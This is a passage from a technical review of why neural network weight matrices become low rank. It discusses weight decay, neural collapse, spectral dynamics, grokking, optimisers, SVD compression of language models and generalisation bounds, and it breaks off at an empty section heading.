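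Their theorem extends this to classes that have only partly shrunk. Let V be the average squared distance of the features and labels from their cluster means, under the best grouping of the examples into at most K clusters. Replacing each example with its cluster mean changes the gradient by at most M·V, where M bounds certain second derivatives of the gradient. The first-order changes cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The layer is therefore within M·V/λ of a matrix of rank at most K.

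This is a more believable route to low rank than identical batch gradients, since classes do shrink in practice. The difficulty is that the constant M depends on the trained weights. The proof also needs smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. An earlier version of the paper, *Neural Rank Collapse*, gives an explicit constant for linear networks that contains a factor of √d/λ, where d is the input dimension. With d = 784 and λ = 0.0005, V would have to be below 0.00002 for the bound to place the matrix within a distance of 1 from rank K.

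The experiments show the effect at more realistic values. Zangrando and colleagues trained four-layer networks on ten Gaussian clusters, varied λ and the cluster width, and plotted the relative tail energy τ_10. For every λ, all the matrices had essentially rank 10 once the clusters were tight enough, and stronger decay lowered τ_10.

They also prove that full shrinkage in every intermediate layer is optimal in the limit of weak decay. The proof requires a first hidden layer with as many units as training examples, no decay on the first matrix, and a condition that excludes features of rank below K.

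### Why low rank undoes neural collapse

That last condition matters because solutions of lower rank can be better. Neural collapse makes the rank exactly K. Each class shrinks to its mean, so the rank is at most K. The K class means are perpendicular and equal in length, so they have K equal singular values and the rank can't be lower.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, study the last L layers of a ReLU classifier with squared loss. They treat the features entering those layers as free variables with their own L2 penalty, reasoning that the rest of the network can produce any features. They prove that neural collapse is not the global minimum with at least 6 classes and at least 4 layers, or with at least 10 classes and at least 3 layers.

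The proof constructs a better solution. For ten classes, it uses five feature directions, which form exactly ten pairs, and assigns each class a different pair. The ten class means then span only five dimensions. Before the last layer, there are ten units, one for each pair, that subtract the two directions in their pair and add the other three. At the unit for the pair {a, b}, a class scores −2 if it has the same pair, 0 if it shares one direction and +2 if it shares none. The ReLU turns the −2 into 0, and the resulting 10×10 matrix of scores has rank 10. The last layer can therefore separate all ten classes, although the layers before it have rank 5.

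For K classes, this construction needs a rank of about √(2K). It achieves a lower loss than neural collapse for the same reason that depth favours low rank in linear networks. A linear network couldn't use this construction because it can't restore lost rank at the end. The advantage grows slowly with the number of classes. With four layers, the ratio of its loss to that of neural collapse falls in proportion to K^(−1/10), which is a factor of two at 1,000 classes, ignoring constants. With two classes or two layers, neural collapse is optimal.

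Low rank conflicts only with the spreading of the class means. Súkeník and colleagues prove that in every optimal solution, all examples of a class still map to a single point in the last layer.

Training can find low-rank solutions. In this model with ten classes, four layers and λ = 0.004, gradient descent ended with intermediate ranks between 5 and 8. With ordinary L2 regularisation of a whole image classifier (a ResNet-20 followed by five fully connected layers), the class means in the third fully connected layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST. But the classifier runs used λ = 0.08 and 0.04, around a hundred times ordinary values. With weak decay or wide layers, training often ended in neural collapse instead, at a higher loss. Zangrando and colleagues expect solutions of rank below K to be exceptional, which fits the results with weak decay or wide layers better than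 the low-rank runs.

| Source | Network | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Better Generalization* | Two-layer ReLU, one output | Every batch gradient at most ε | First matrix within 2Bε/λ of rank one |
| Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori | Deep linear, one output | Stationary point | Every layer has rank at most one |
| Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori | Deep ReLU-type, one output | Stationary point | Average σ_1/‖W‖ has a lower bound that grows with λ |
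| Timor and colleagues | Very deep ReLU, one output | Smallest weights that fit the data | Average stable rank near 1 or 2 |
| Timor and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, width 2 | Gradient flow, no decay, two inputs more than 90° apart | First matrix has rank two |
| Zangrando and colleagues | Deep, smooth activations | Stationary point, clustered features | Later layers within M·V/λ of rank K |
| Súkeník and colleagues | Last L ReLU layers, free input features | Global minimum, enough classes and layers | A solution of rank about √(2K) beats rank K |

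### Collapse without classes

Regression networks have no classes, so Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, propose a counterpart to neural collapse for networks with t outputs. In a collapsed layer, nearly all the variance of the features lies in t directions, which match the targets up to rotation and scale. The strongest input directions of the weights align with the features, and a linear map from the features predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does.

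They found all four properties in several layers near the output of networks that estimated age from photographs, speed and steering from driving images, and robot actions from sensor readings. The rank followed the number of dimensions in which the targets actually varied. In one task the four targets were repeated measurements of the same running time, and the features collapsed to about one direction instead of four.

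Rangamani and Unal then trained a ResNet-18 on the driving images with λ = 0, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005. All four networks reached low training and test loss, but only the one with λ = 0.005 collapsed. Stronger decay also lowered the stable rank of the weight matrices. At the weak settings, much of the random initialisation remained. Even if the learning rate had never dropped, about 68% of the initial weights would have remained at λ = 0.00005.

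Features can also become low rank while the weights do not, because only decay removes the initial random weights along directions that the features don't use. Too much decay can worsen the fit even when the layers collapse, as happened with λ = 0.001 on synthetic data.

No theorem yet predicts deep regression collapse. The natural approach would be to prove that collapse is optimal when the features are free variables, but the low-rank constructions of Súkeník and colleagues suggest that it may not be.

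## How do singular values change during real training?

Most of the theorems describe where training ends. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tracked the singular values of whole networks during training. David Yunis extended the work in the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. In four quite different networks, a few singular values grew much faster than the rest, and weight decay concentrated the spectrum further.

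### Four networks from start to finish

| Network | Task | Optimiser and learning rate | λ values plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | Classifying CIFAR-10 images | SGD with momentum, 0.1 | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 |
| U-Net (convolutional) | Generating handwritten digits | AdamW, 0.0003 | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| LSTM (reads a sequence step by step) | Transcribing speech | AdamW, 0.0003 | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |
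| 12-layer transformer | Predicting Wikipedia text | AdamW, 0.0006 | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |

Yunis took most of the settings from earlier papers, so the runs resemble ordinary practice. Before the sweep over weight decay, the coefficient λ was 0.0001 for VGG-16 and 0.1 for the LSTM and the transformer. The singular values became more concentrated during training in nearly every weight matrix of all four networks. In VGG-16, their concentration changed abruptly when the learning rate dropped tenfold.

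Changes in rank appear only in plots of entropy, which is the logarithm of the entropy rank, so they look smaller than they are. In a layer with 768 singular values, a 10% fall in entropy means the entropy rank has roughly halved.

Yunis's thesis also includes larger language models, four from the Pythia suite, which range from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and have public checkpoints from throughout training. Their singular values again grew unequally, though they also shrank as training went on. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had proportionally fewer large singular values than the 410-million-parameter one.

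The strongest singular directions also settle first. Yunis compared each direction during training with its counterpart in the final matrix, and the strongest ones reached their final orientation well before the weaker ones. This suggests that the gradients repeatedly point along the same few directions, which could not be shown by only counting the directions.

### Why large singular values pull ahead

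The usual explanation comes from networks without nonlinear functions, which Arora and colleagues analysed in 2019. Suppose a network multiplies L balanced matrices, so that each has the singular value s = σ^(1/L) where the product has σ. If the loss pushes σ upward with strength g, each layer's gradient also contains the other L − 1 factors of s, so ds/dt = g·s^(L−1). The product therefore obeys

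dσ/dt = L·σ^(2 − 2/L)·g

For L = 1, the growth rate doesn't depend on σ. For L = 2, the equation is the earlier one for two factors without its decay term. In deeper networks, the growth rate increases more steeply with σ.

For example, take two directions that both start at σ = 0.001, with constant pushes of 1 and 0.5. When the first reaches 0.5 in a single matrix, the second has reached 0.25 and holds 20% of the energy. In a product of two matrices, the second has reached only 0.022 and holds 0.2%. This gap arises without weight decay, but it depends on starting small. If both directions started at 0.4, they would still be close together when the first reached 0.5.

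The calculation requires the output directions of each layer to line up with the input directions of the next. Yunis's thesis tests this by computing the absolute value of the inner product between the i-th strongest output direction of one matrix and the i-th strongest input direction of the next. This value is 1 if the directions coincide and averages about 0.03 for unrelated directions in 768 dimensions. The layers were not aligned at the start. Weak alignment appeared among the top directions soon after training began, then became more diffuse. The LSTM showed faint alignment around the first epoch. In the transformer, alignment was clearest between the query and key matrices, which have no nonlinear function between them.

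Large singular values therefore grow faster even where the theory's main assumption fails. In one version of a workshop abstract, *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) write that this growth occurs despite weak alignment. In another version, Yunis and colleagues write that it correlates with increased alignment. Both can be true, since alignment can rise slightly and remain weak, but the thesis keeps the emphasis on growth despite weak alignment. The test is also incomplete because it ignores skip connections and, for convolutions, uses only the centre position of the next filter.

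Gradient noise may also spread the spectrum. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) models SGD as a continuous random process and derives that the squared singular values follow Dyson Brownian motion, in which noise drives neighbouring values apart. Its predictions matched measured spectra in transformers and fully connected networks. This mechanism doesn't require alignment between layers, but it also doesn't explain why the top directions are so useful.

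### Moderate decay and collapse

In all four networks, stronger decay lowered the rank further, and too much decay shrank the whole matrix towards zero. The λ at which this happened differed between networks. Yunis's explanation is that the large singular values do most to reduce the loss, so a network under mild decay keeps those and loses the rest.

Part of the effect is that decay erases the random starting weights. With VGG-16's learning-rate schedule and momentum, λ = 0.0001 shrinks them to about 3% of their original size by the end of training, and λ = 0.001 leaves essentially nothing. For the U-Net, λ = 0.1 leaves about a quarter if the learning rate stays constant, and λ = 1 leaves less than a millionth. Leftover noise therefore explains part of the difference between no decay and the first nonzero λ in the VGG-16 sweep. It can't explain the further fall at higher λ, because almost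 no noise is left to erase.

The collapse is also consistent with how quickly weight decay shrinks past updates. At λ = 0.1, VGG-16's weights lose most of any one gradient's contribution within about 20 steps, which cover 5% of the training images, so the matrix mostly reflects the last few batches.

Unexpectedly, neighbouring layers aligned clearly in the transformer with the strongest decay, even across the nonlinear functions in its fully connected blocks. This is the closest any of the four networks came to the balanced layers of the linear theory, but it happened at a decay strength nobody would use in practice.

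Andriianov and colleagues give an actual entropy rank for a language model, though under their spectral decay instead of ordinary weight decay. They trained a 257-million-parameter model of the LLaMA design on educational web text. With their coefficient at 0.7, the mean entropy rank was 2.17 times lower than with no decay, and the validation loss was 1.10% higher. (The coefficient is not comparable with an ordinary λ.)

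### Spectra during grokking

Rank changes most abruptly during grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly succeeds on them. Most studies of grokking use small arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 97.

Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this kind of task. With 30% of all possible sums as training data and weight decay λ = 1, the error on new sums fell together with the rank of every weight matrix. Without decay, neither fell by the end of training. With 90% of the sums and no decay, the network learned the task and had low rank from early in training. A 12-layer fully connected network trained on 2,000 handwritten digits with λ = 0.01 also lost rank as it grokked.

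Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, directly measured how much rank a network can lose just by losing its initial noise, separately from other causes. Their one-layer transformer trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, so decay multiplied the weights by 0.999 at each step. By step 4,000, decay had shrunk the contribution of the initial weights to 2% of its original size. The entropy rank of the matrix that feeds the transformer's fully connected block had fallen to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later grokked.

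A second, sharper fall in rank came with grokking. All 29 runs that grokked had memorised their training data by step 250, but they reached 95% accuracy on new sums between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The second fall was steepest about 900 steps after a run reached 95%, however late that was. From step 4,000 to the end, the entropy rank fell by 60% in runs that grokked and by 15–23% in seven that did not. Measured by R_0.01, the same matrix's rank ended at about 18 out of 128 in the runs that grokked and between 68 and 84 in the seven that did not.

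Six of the seven runs that failed to grok used weaker decay (λ = 0.1 or 0.3), so the comparison mixes the effect of grokking with the effect of λ. The seventh used λ = 1 and had about as many strong directions as the runs that grokked had beforehand. That is only one run, but it suggests that strong decay alone did not produce the second fall.

Low rank also doesn't seem to trigger grokking. The second fall began after accuracy on new sums had already started to rise in 28 of the 29 runs. Mehendale and Chopra then forced low rank from the start by writing a weight matrix as a product of two thin ones. Splitting a matrix changes training by itself, so they compared each run with one that used a split matrix of full rank. Capping the fully connected block's input matrix at 32 directions barely changed the average time to grok, which was 14,350 steps against 14,100. With a cap of 16, only three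 of five runs grokked, even though the finished network needs only about 13 directions.

### Low rank without decay

Galanti and colleagues concluded that weight decay is essential for low rank, but the singular values of several networks become more concentrated during training even without it. These networks include the transformer trained on 90% of the sums and a four-layer fully connected network in Yunis's thesis, trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD. The fully connected network's middle layers had much lower rank when the labels were correct than when they were random, so changing the labels alone can change the rank.

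The clearest numbers come from a second network in Mehendale and Chopra, with one hidden layer of 128 units that square their inputs. It grokked at almost the same time for every decay value they tried from 0 to 0.1. But stronger decay limited the later fall in the entropy rank of its first matrix, which was 14.9% with no decay, 9.7% at λ = 0.01 and 0.5% at λ = 0.1.

The cause is the constant ε in Adam's denominator. Late in training the gradients are so small that √v is below ε for nearly every weight, and the step m/(√v + ε) becomes m/ε. With a learning rate of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, AdamW then acts as gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. Tiny gradients keep enlarging the strongest directions, and decay limits how far they grow. Mehendale and Chopra confirmed this by continuing three runs from step 20,000 to 100,000 with different optimisers. All the runs in the table have the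 same decay per step except the one marked. The stable ranks are calculated from the average norms that Mehendale and Chopra report.

| Continuation | Largest singular value | Entropy rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 111 | 115.1 | 43 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 85 | 117.8 | 60 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 203 | 104.8 | 26 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸, no decay | 261 | 97.8 | 23 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁹ | 318 | 94.7 | 25 |
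| SGD with momentum, matched to ε = 10⁻⁸ | 216 | 103.8 | 26 |

SGD with momentum gives nearly the same result as AdamW at the matched rate, so the size of the step matters here, not Adam's rescaling. Weight decay probably had nothing to remove in this network because the task uses almost all of its directions. Keeping the outputs within 10% of their original values took at least 122 of the 128 directions.

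How much the rank fell depends heavily on the measure. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the entropy rank dropped by 9% and the stable rank by about 39%. The threshold count that Galanti and colleagues used reacts even less than the entropy rank. Consider again the 100×100 matrix with one strong singular value and 99 equal weak ones, and let the strong one pull away:

| Strong value ÷ weak value | Threshold count (10⁻³) | 95% pseudo-rank, as a count | Entropy rank | R_0.1 | Stable rank |
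|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 95 | 88 | 81 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 95 | 72 | 51 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 20 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 |

Without decay, the initial random weights stay in the matrix, so the weak singular values rarely fall to a thousandth of the strongest. The number of singular values above such a threshold can therefore stay constant while the matrix becomes strongly concentrated by every energy-based measure. This explains much of the disagreement, since a few directions can dominate without decay, but decay is close to necessary for removing the weak ones.

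Training length accounts for another part. When the squaring network first reached 95% accuracy on new sums, its entropy rank was 115.9, slightly above the 114.6 of its random starting weights. Almost all of the eventual decrease (99%) came later, so stopping there would have hidden the fall in rank. A short run with weight decay may also look just like one without it. Small initial weights instead concentrate the spectrum early, and the weaker directions catch up with longer training if the data determine them too. The low-rank solution can be expected to last only when the data leave gaps, as in filling in a partly known matrix.

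Some claims about low rank also concern a network's features rather than its weights. Huh and colleagues, whom researchers often cite for the claim that depth produces low rank without weight decay, studied the Gram matrix, which holds the inner products between the features of every pair of examples. Those features come from multiplying many layers, and multiplying even random matrices concentrates the spectrum. The product of L large, random n × n matrices has a participation ratio of n/(L + 1), so ten layers give n/11 before any training, while each layer separately has n/2. Low-rank features in a deep network therefore don't imply low-rank weights.

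### Muon and sharpness-aware minimisation

For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of gradients, as momentum does, then sets all of the average's nonzero singular values to about one. If the average is UΣVᵀ, the step is approximately UVᵀ. Directions where the gradient is strong therefore get no larger a step than directions where it is weak, so Muon should make the weight matrix's singular values more equal.

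*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that training a 160-million-parameter NanoGPT language model with Muon raised the entropy and effective rank of its feed-forward matrices and lowered the share of energy in their largest singular values. This held for feed-forward layers with and without a gate, an extra matrix that scales each unit's output.

Zhong and colleagues combined Muon with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low under small changes. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, Muon kept the ranks of the weights, gradients and features higher than AdamW did across the range of ρ, but a large ρ lowered all three.

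Weight decay can't explain much of these differences. All the runs used λ = 0.05 and a peak learning rate of 0.0005, which fell to zero along a cosine curve over 120 epochs. With these settings, decay shrinks the initial weights only to roughly 86% of their original size, so the optimisers must have changed the rank through the updates they added. Because so much of the initial weights remains, the high weight ranks under Muon include a good deal of random noise from initialisation, and a comparison at stronger decay could give different results.

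## Can the small singular values be removed?

A network can depend on a layer's small singular values even when they hold little of the layer's energy. Researchers test this by truncating the layer's SVD. They keep the r largest singular values, set the rest to zero, and measure the network's loss or accuracy again. In networks trained with ordinary weight decay, anything beyond mild truncation usually harms performance, and language models are harmed most.

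### Error in the weights and error in the output

For an input x, truncating W to rank r removes σ_i(v_iᵀx)u_i from the output for every dropped direction i. The u_i are perpendicular, so the average squared error in the output is

σ_{r+1}²a_{r+1} + σ_{r+2}²a_{r+2} + …

where a_i is the average of (v_iᵀx)², the strength of the inputs along v_i. If all the a_i are equal, this error is proportional to the tail energy. If they differ, a weak direction can matter more than a strong one. In the earlier 2×2 example, the weak direction holds 5 of the 50 units of energy. If the inputs have 20 times as much squared strength along it as along the strong direction, it contributes 100 units to the output and the strong direction only 45. Dropping 10% of the weights' energy would then lose 69% of the output's.

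The inputs to real layers are very uneven, and *SigmaScale* (2026) attributes the poor performance of plain SVD on neural networks partly to outliers in them. The usual remedy, which *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) describes, is to minimise the output error directly. If the columns of X are sample inputs and S is a square matrix with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, then ‖EX‖² = ‖ES‖² for any change E in the weights, because both equal the trace of E·XXᵀ·Eᵀ. Truncating the SVD of WS and multiplying the result by S⁻¹ therefore gives the rank-r matrix with the smallest output error on those samples. Among popular compression methods for language models, SVD-LLM can apply this step, and ASVD uses a simpler version that rescales each input channel separately.

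Even a small error in one layer's output can harm the model's predictions, because later layers may amplify it. *Complete-SVD* (2026) therefore measures the error in the scores that the whole model produces for the next token.

### Truncating ordinary networks

Truncating an m × n matrix to rank r saves memory only if r is below mn/(m + n), because the two factors hold r(m + n) numbers. *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Sub-Space Networks for Large Language Models* (Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) calls this limit the break-even rank. It is half of full rank for a square layer, as *SkipCat* (2025) also states, and 80% for a layer four times as long as it is wide. A square layer factored to 90% of its original parameter count therefore keeps only 45% of its singular directions.

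González-Martínez and Liu (2026), in *SLORR*, continued training a pretrained ViT-B/16 vision transformer on ImageNet for 30 epochs, with and without a penalty that favours low rank. The penalty, ‖W‖_*²/‖W‖², raises singular values larger than ‖W‖²/‖W‖_* and lowers the others. They then truncated the layers so that each kept about the same share of its parameters.

| Parameters kept | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, low-rank penalty |
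|---|---|---|
| All (no truncation) | 84.1% | 83.0% |
| 90% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| 70% | 69.4% | 82.1% |
| 60% | 52.4% | 80.6% |
| 51% | 17.8% | 70.6% |
| 41% | 1.1% | 6.7% |

Without the penalty, accuracy collapsed well before truncation had reduced the layers to a quarter of full rank. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, did somewhat better. Its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 62.5% when it kept 63% of its parameters, and to 40.3% when it kept 54%. The penalty lowered the transformer's accuracy by about one point before truncation and made it far easier to compress.

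They also trained language models with 135 million and 560 million parameters. Without the penalty, removing even a small share of the parameters by plain SVD sharply raised the models' perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Training the smaller model on four or eight times as much text made it less compressible, with or without the penalty. Longer training normally brings more total decay, so if decay were the only factor, the model should have become more compressible. Extra text may make more directions useful, which could also explain why the fully trained OLMo-2 model stayed near full rank.

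In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model by size into ten equal groups, removed one group from every matrix of a given type, and measured perplexity on text from books. Removing the largest tenth did the most harm. In the query, key and value matrices, the harm shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a middle tenth.

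The singular vectors of these small values also resembled the principal directions of the layer's inputs far more than random vectors would, which suggests that training shaped them. This doesn't show that the inputs are strong along these vectors, because Staats and colleagues compared each one with its best match among all the principal directions, strong or weak.

Fine-tuning can make the small singular values matter more. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes/no questions left its final accuracy about the same, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. They suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about small singular values, since one study fine-tuned before truncating and another did not fine-tune at all.

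Initial noise that weight decay has not yet erased is not always safe to remove, even if it follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. They then removed singular values from those two layers in each network until 80% of the sum was gone. The fully trained network's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50%, while the partly frozen network's fell from 46% to chance because its later layers had adapted to details of the random ones.

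The number of singular values a network needs also depends on the task. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), two per layer were enough for an easy task on handwritten digits, but a harder one needed more.

### Subtracting instead of scaling

If ordinary training leaves useful information in weak directions, a different kind of decay might teach the network to manage without them. Andriianov and colleagues designed spectral weight decay for this purpose. The optimiser first takes its usual step ηΔ without decay, and the decay step then subtracts a matrix built from the result:

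Z = W − ηΔ, with singular value decomposition Z = UΣVᵀ

W ← Z − ηλUVᵀ

UVᵀ has the same singular directions as Z, but all its nonzero singular values are 1, so the step lowers each singular value of Z by ηλ, which shrinks the small ones by a larger fraction. This update follows from a nuclear-norm penalty on each whole matrix. Ordinary decay imposes such a penalty only on products of matrices, as in attention layers.

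Computing an SVD at every step would be too slow, so the method approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication, as Muon does. A singular value below ηλ overshoots zero and reverses direction, whereas an exact version would stop at zero. On a 124-million-parameter model, the exact version reached almost the same entropy rank but ended with a higher loss.

Andriianov and colleagues found that truncating each matrix to its own entropy rank preserved the quality of a 124-million-parameter model trained with λ = 1, while truncating further raised the loss sharply. Plain SVD made the model 1.43 times smaller and raised its validation loss from 3.113 to 3.149. SVD-LLM made it 1.42 times smaller with a loss of 3.133. Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests changed by less than half a percentage point with either method. The researchers did not truncate the token embeddings or output layer,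 because doing so badly damaged the model.

This is partly because the entropy rank is a lenient cutoff. In a large random square matrix, it is about 81% of full rank, and the largest singular values up to that rank hold 99.4% of the energy. Truncating such a matrix to its entropy rank would change it little, but the two factors would take up 1.6 times as much memory as the original.

The largest comparison used models with 500 million parameters and allowed the loss to rise by 4%. At a loss of about 3, this raises perplexity by about 13%. Models trained with spectral decay could be compressed 1.89×, to 53% of their parameters, and those trained with ordinary decay 1.14×, to 88%. The speedups were smaller, at 1.18× and 1.01×, because a factorised layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. They were measured at a batch size of 256, and the factorised models were faster than the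 originals only at large batch sizes.

The 1.14× figure shows that ordinary decay leaves little usable low rank in a language model of this size. The singular values may still be somewhat concentrated, since a square layer whose required rank falls from 81% to 50% of full rank still saves no memory. Even the 12% saving may not come from decay, because almost any trained model can be truncated somewhat within a 4% loss budget.

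Applying the penalty late in training raises the loss more. Andriianov and colleagues took a 124-million-parameter model trained with ordinary decay and continued training it with spectral decay for 1,000 steps. The mean entropy rank fell by 15.9%, and the loss rose by 2.46%. In the 257-million-parameter model that had spectral decay from the start, the rank fell by more than half and the loss rose by only 1.10%. Although the two models differ in size, the contrast suggests that networks come to use the weak directions during ordinary training, and that they learn to do without them much more easily from the start than later. Among alternatives to Adam, Lion gave a similar trade-off between rank and loss, but with Muon, large reductions in rank raised the loss steeply.

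### Can the spectrum predict the damage?

Mingxue Xu tried to predict how much accuracy a model would lose before compressing it. The study covered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion, and four compression methods: plain SVD, two versions of ASVD, and SVD-LLM. Xu compared 42 hand-written formulas and 20 that a search program found. To test a formula, Xu fitted it to all the compressed models except one, predicted that model's accuracy loss, and repeated this for each model. Each formula's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

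The most successful formula was γ times the average stable rank, where γ is the share of parameters kept. With ASVD, its correlation was 0.890 when Xu compressed only attention layers and 0.839 when only feed-forward layers were compressed. Over all layer types, the best formula for plain SVD reached only 0.280. Plain SVD and the stable rank both ignore how strong the inputs are along each direction, which may be why plain SVD's damage to accuracy is hard to predict. For perplexity, the best correlation over all layer types was only 0.093, but correlations reached 0.622 for attention layers alone (with plain SVD) and 0.736 for feed-forward layers alone (with SVD-LLM).

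The high correlations should be treated with some caution because they are the best results from many combinations of formulas, methods and layer types. Xu explains the formula as the aggressiveness of compression times the matrix's resistance to it, but γ is the share kept, so a larger γ means milder compression. Milder compression should reduce the damage and a higher stable rank should increase it, so a single product can't represent both effects.

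Xu's theoretical argument is also weak at practical ranks. It relies on the inequality τ_k ≥ 1 − k/(stable rank). For a layer with a stable rank of 100, the inequality gives no information once k reaches 100, and compressed language models often keep hundreds of directions per layer.

Compression can also damage a model without lowering its accuracy. A multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model ranks first, so it can stay the same even if every answer becomes less likely. In Xu's results, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on one test to 0.20 on another.

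### A network that needs its tail

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Yongzhong Xu, 2025) reports a case in which truncation fails even though it keeps most of the energy. Xu trained small transformers to add two numbers, multiply them, and add their squares, all modulo 97. The three tasks were trained together, with shared transformer layers and separate output layers. Xu used three model sizes and five values of λ from 0.1 to 1.0, and every run grokked, reaching about 98% accuracy or more on new examples.

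Xu then truncated every matrix in the shared layers to the same rank and left the embeddings and output layers as trained. With 50 directions per matrix, which kept about 88% of the energy, accuracy was at chance, about 1%. It recovered only at 80 to 100 directions. Stronger decay made truncation more harmful, as accuracy at rank 64 shows:

| Model | Width | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
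| 315,000 parameters | 128 | 67% | 22% | 3.5% |
| 580,000 parameters | 128 | 87% | 38% | 3.3% |
| 2.2 million parameters | 256 | 74% | 70% | 8.2% |

Xu concludes that strong decay pushes essential information into the small singular values. But Xu truncated the change in each matrix since initialisation, W_final − W_init, rather than the trained weights, and then added the truncated change back to W_init to rebuild the network.

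This choice matters a lot under weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001, the smallest model took about 157,000 steps to grok at λ = 0.1 and about 25,000 at λ = 1.0. In both cases, decay had shrunk the contribution of the initial weights to less than a millionth of its original size. The trained weights therefore contain almost none of W_init, and the change from initialization contains all of it with a minus sign. Truncating the change leaves part of W_init uncancelled, so the rebuilt network includes random weights that the trained network had lost.

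The spectra support this explanation. At every λ, the changes needed about half of their directions to hold 90% of the energy and nearly 80% to hold 99%, close to the 51% and 77% that a random square matrix needs. The explanation also accounts for the effect of λ. Stronger decay usually leaves smaller trained weights, so the same leftover noise does more harm. For example, suppose a trained matrix has a fifth of the energy of its random starting matrix. The change then has about 1.2 times the starting energy. Leftover noise with 12% of the change's energy has 0.144 times the starting energy, which is almost three-quarters of the energy of the trained matrix.

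Xu also treated all the network's weights as one long vector, tracked its path through training, and found that the path's five main directions were enough to recover 93% to 99% accuracy. Erasing the initial weights subtracts a full-rank matrix from every layer, but it moves this vector along a single direction. A few such directions can therefore cancel the noise that truncating each matrix leaves behind.

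Xu's experiment therefore doesn't show whether the trained matrices themselves are low rank, or whether decay makes them harder to truncate. Mehendale and Chopra studied the trained weights of a transformer that learned a similar task, and one of its matrices needed only about 13 of 128 directions. Xu's networks may need more because they learn three tasks at once. Truncating W_final directly in those networks would show how many directions they need.

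## Does low rank improve generalisation?

A rank-r matrix of size m×n has about r(m+n) free parameters instead of mn, and a model with fewer free parameters has less freedom to memorise its training examples. Theorists have used this to derive upper limits on the generalisation gap, but for networks of ordinary size the limits are larger than any possible gap. In experiments, penalties that lower rank improve generalisation a lot when many training labels are random. On clean data they usually help little or do some harm.

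### From counting parameters to a bound

Suppose a researcher writes down a list of M classifiers before seeing any data. For one classifier, the chance that its error on N training examples understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2Nε²). The chance that this happens to any classifier on the list is at most M times larger. Setting M·e^(−2Nε²) equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a limit that holds for the whole list at once, with probability 1 − δ:

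gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

The training algorithm can then pick any classifier on the list, even after looking at the data.

A network with q parameters of b bits each is one of M = 2^(qb) possibilities, so ln M is 0.69·qb. For a single 1,000×1,000 layer with 8-bit weights and 50,000 training examples, the limit on the generalisation gap is 745 percentage points at full rank, 333 at rank 100 and 47 at rank 2. The gap can't exceed 100 points, so the limit is informative only at rank 9 or below.

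Real training doesn't restrict the weights to a short list in advance, but *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang, 2018) gives a bound for networks compressed after training. Suppose one can compress a trained network into one that has few parameters and belongs to a short list, while changing its scores on the training examples by less than the margin, the lead of the correct class over the runner-up. The compressed network's error on new data is then at most the share of training examples on which the original network had a small margin, plus a term of order √(q/N), up to logarithms. Here q is the number of parameters in the compressed network and N is the number of training examples. A layer of low effective rank is a natural candidate for compression, because one can drop its small singular values. The guarantee covers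 only the compressed network, not the one that training produced.

Ledent and colleagues point out that later researchers obtained informative generalisation bounds for practical networks by compressing and discretising them. Truncating the layers of an ordinary network doesn't remove enough parameters to give such a bound. ViT-B/16, the vision transformer that González-Martínez and Liu truncated, has about 86 million parameters, or 67 for every ImageNet training image. Truncation ruined its accuracy while it still had more than 25 parameters per image.

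### A bound for networks with one hidden layer

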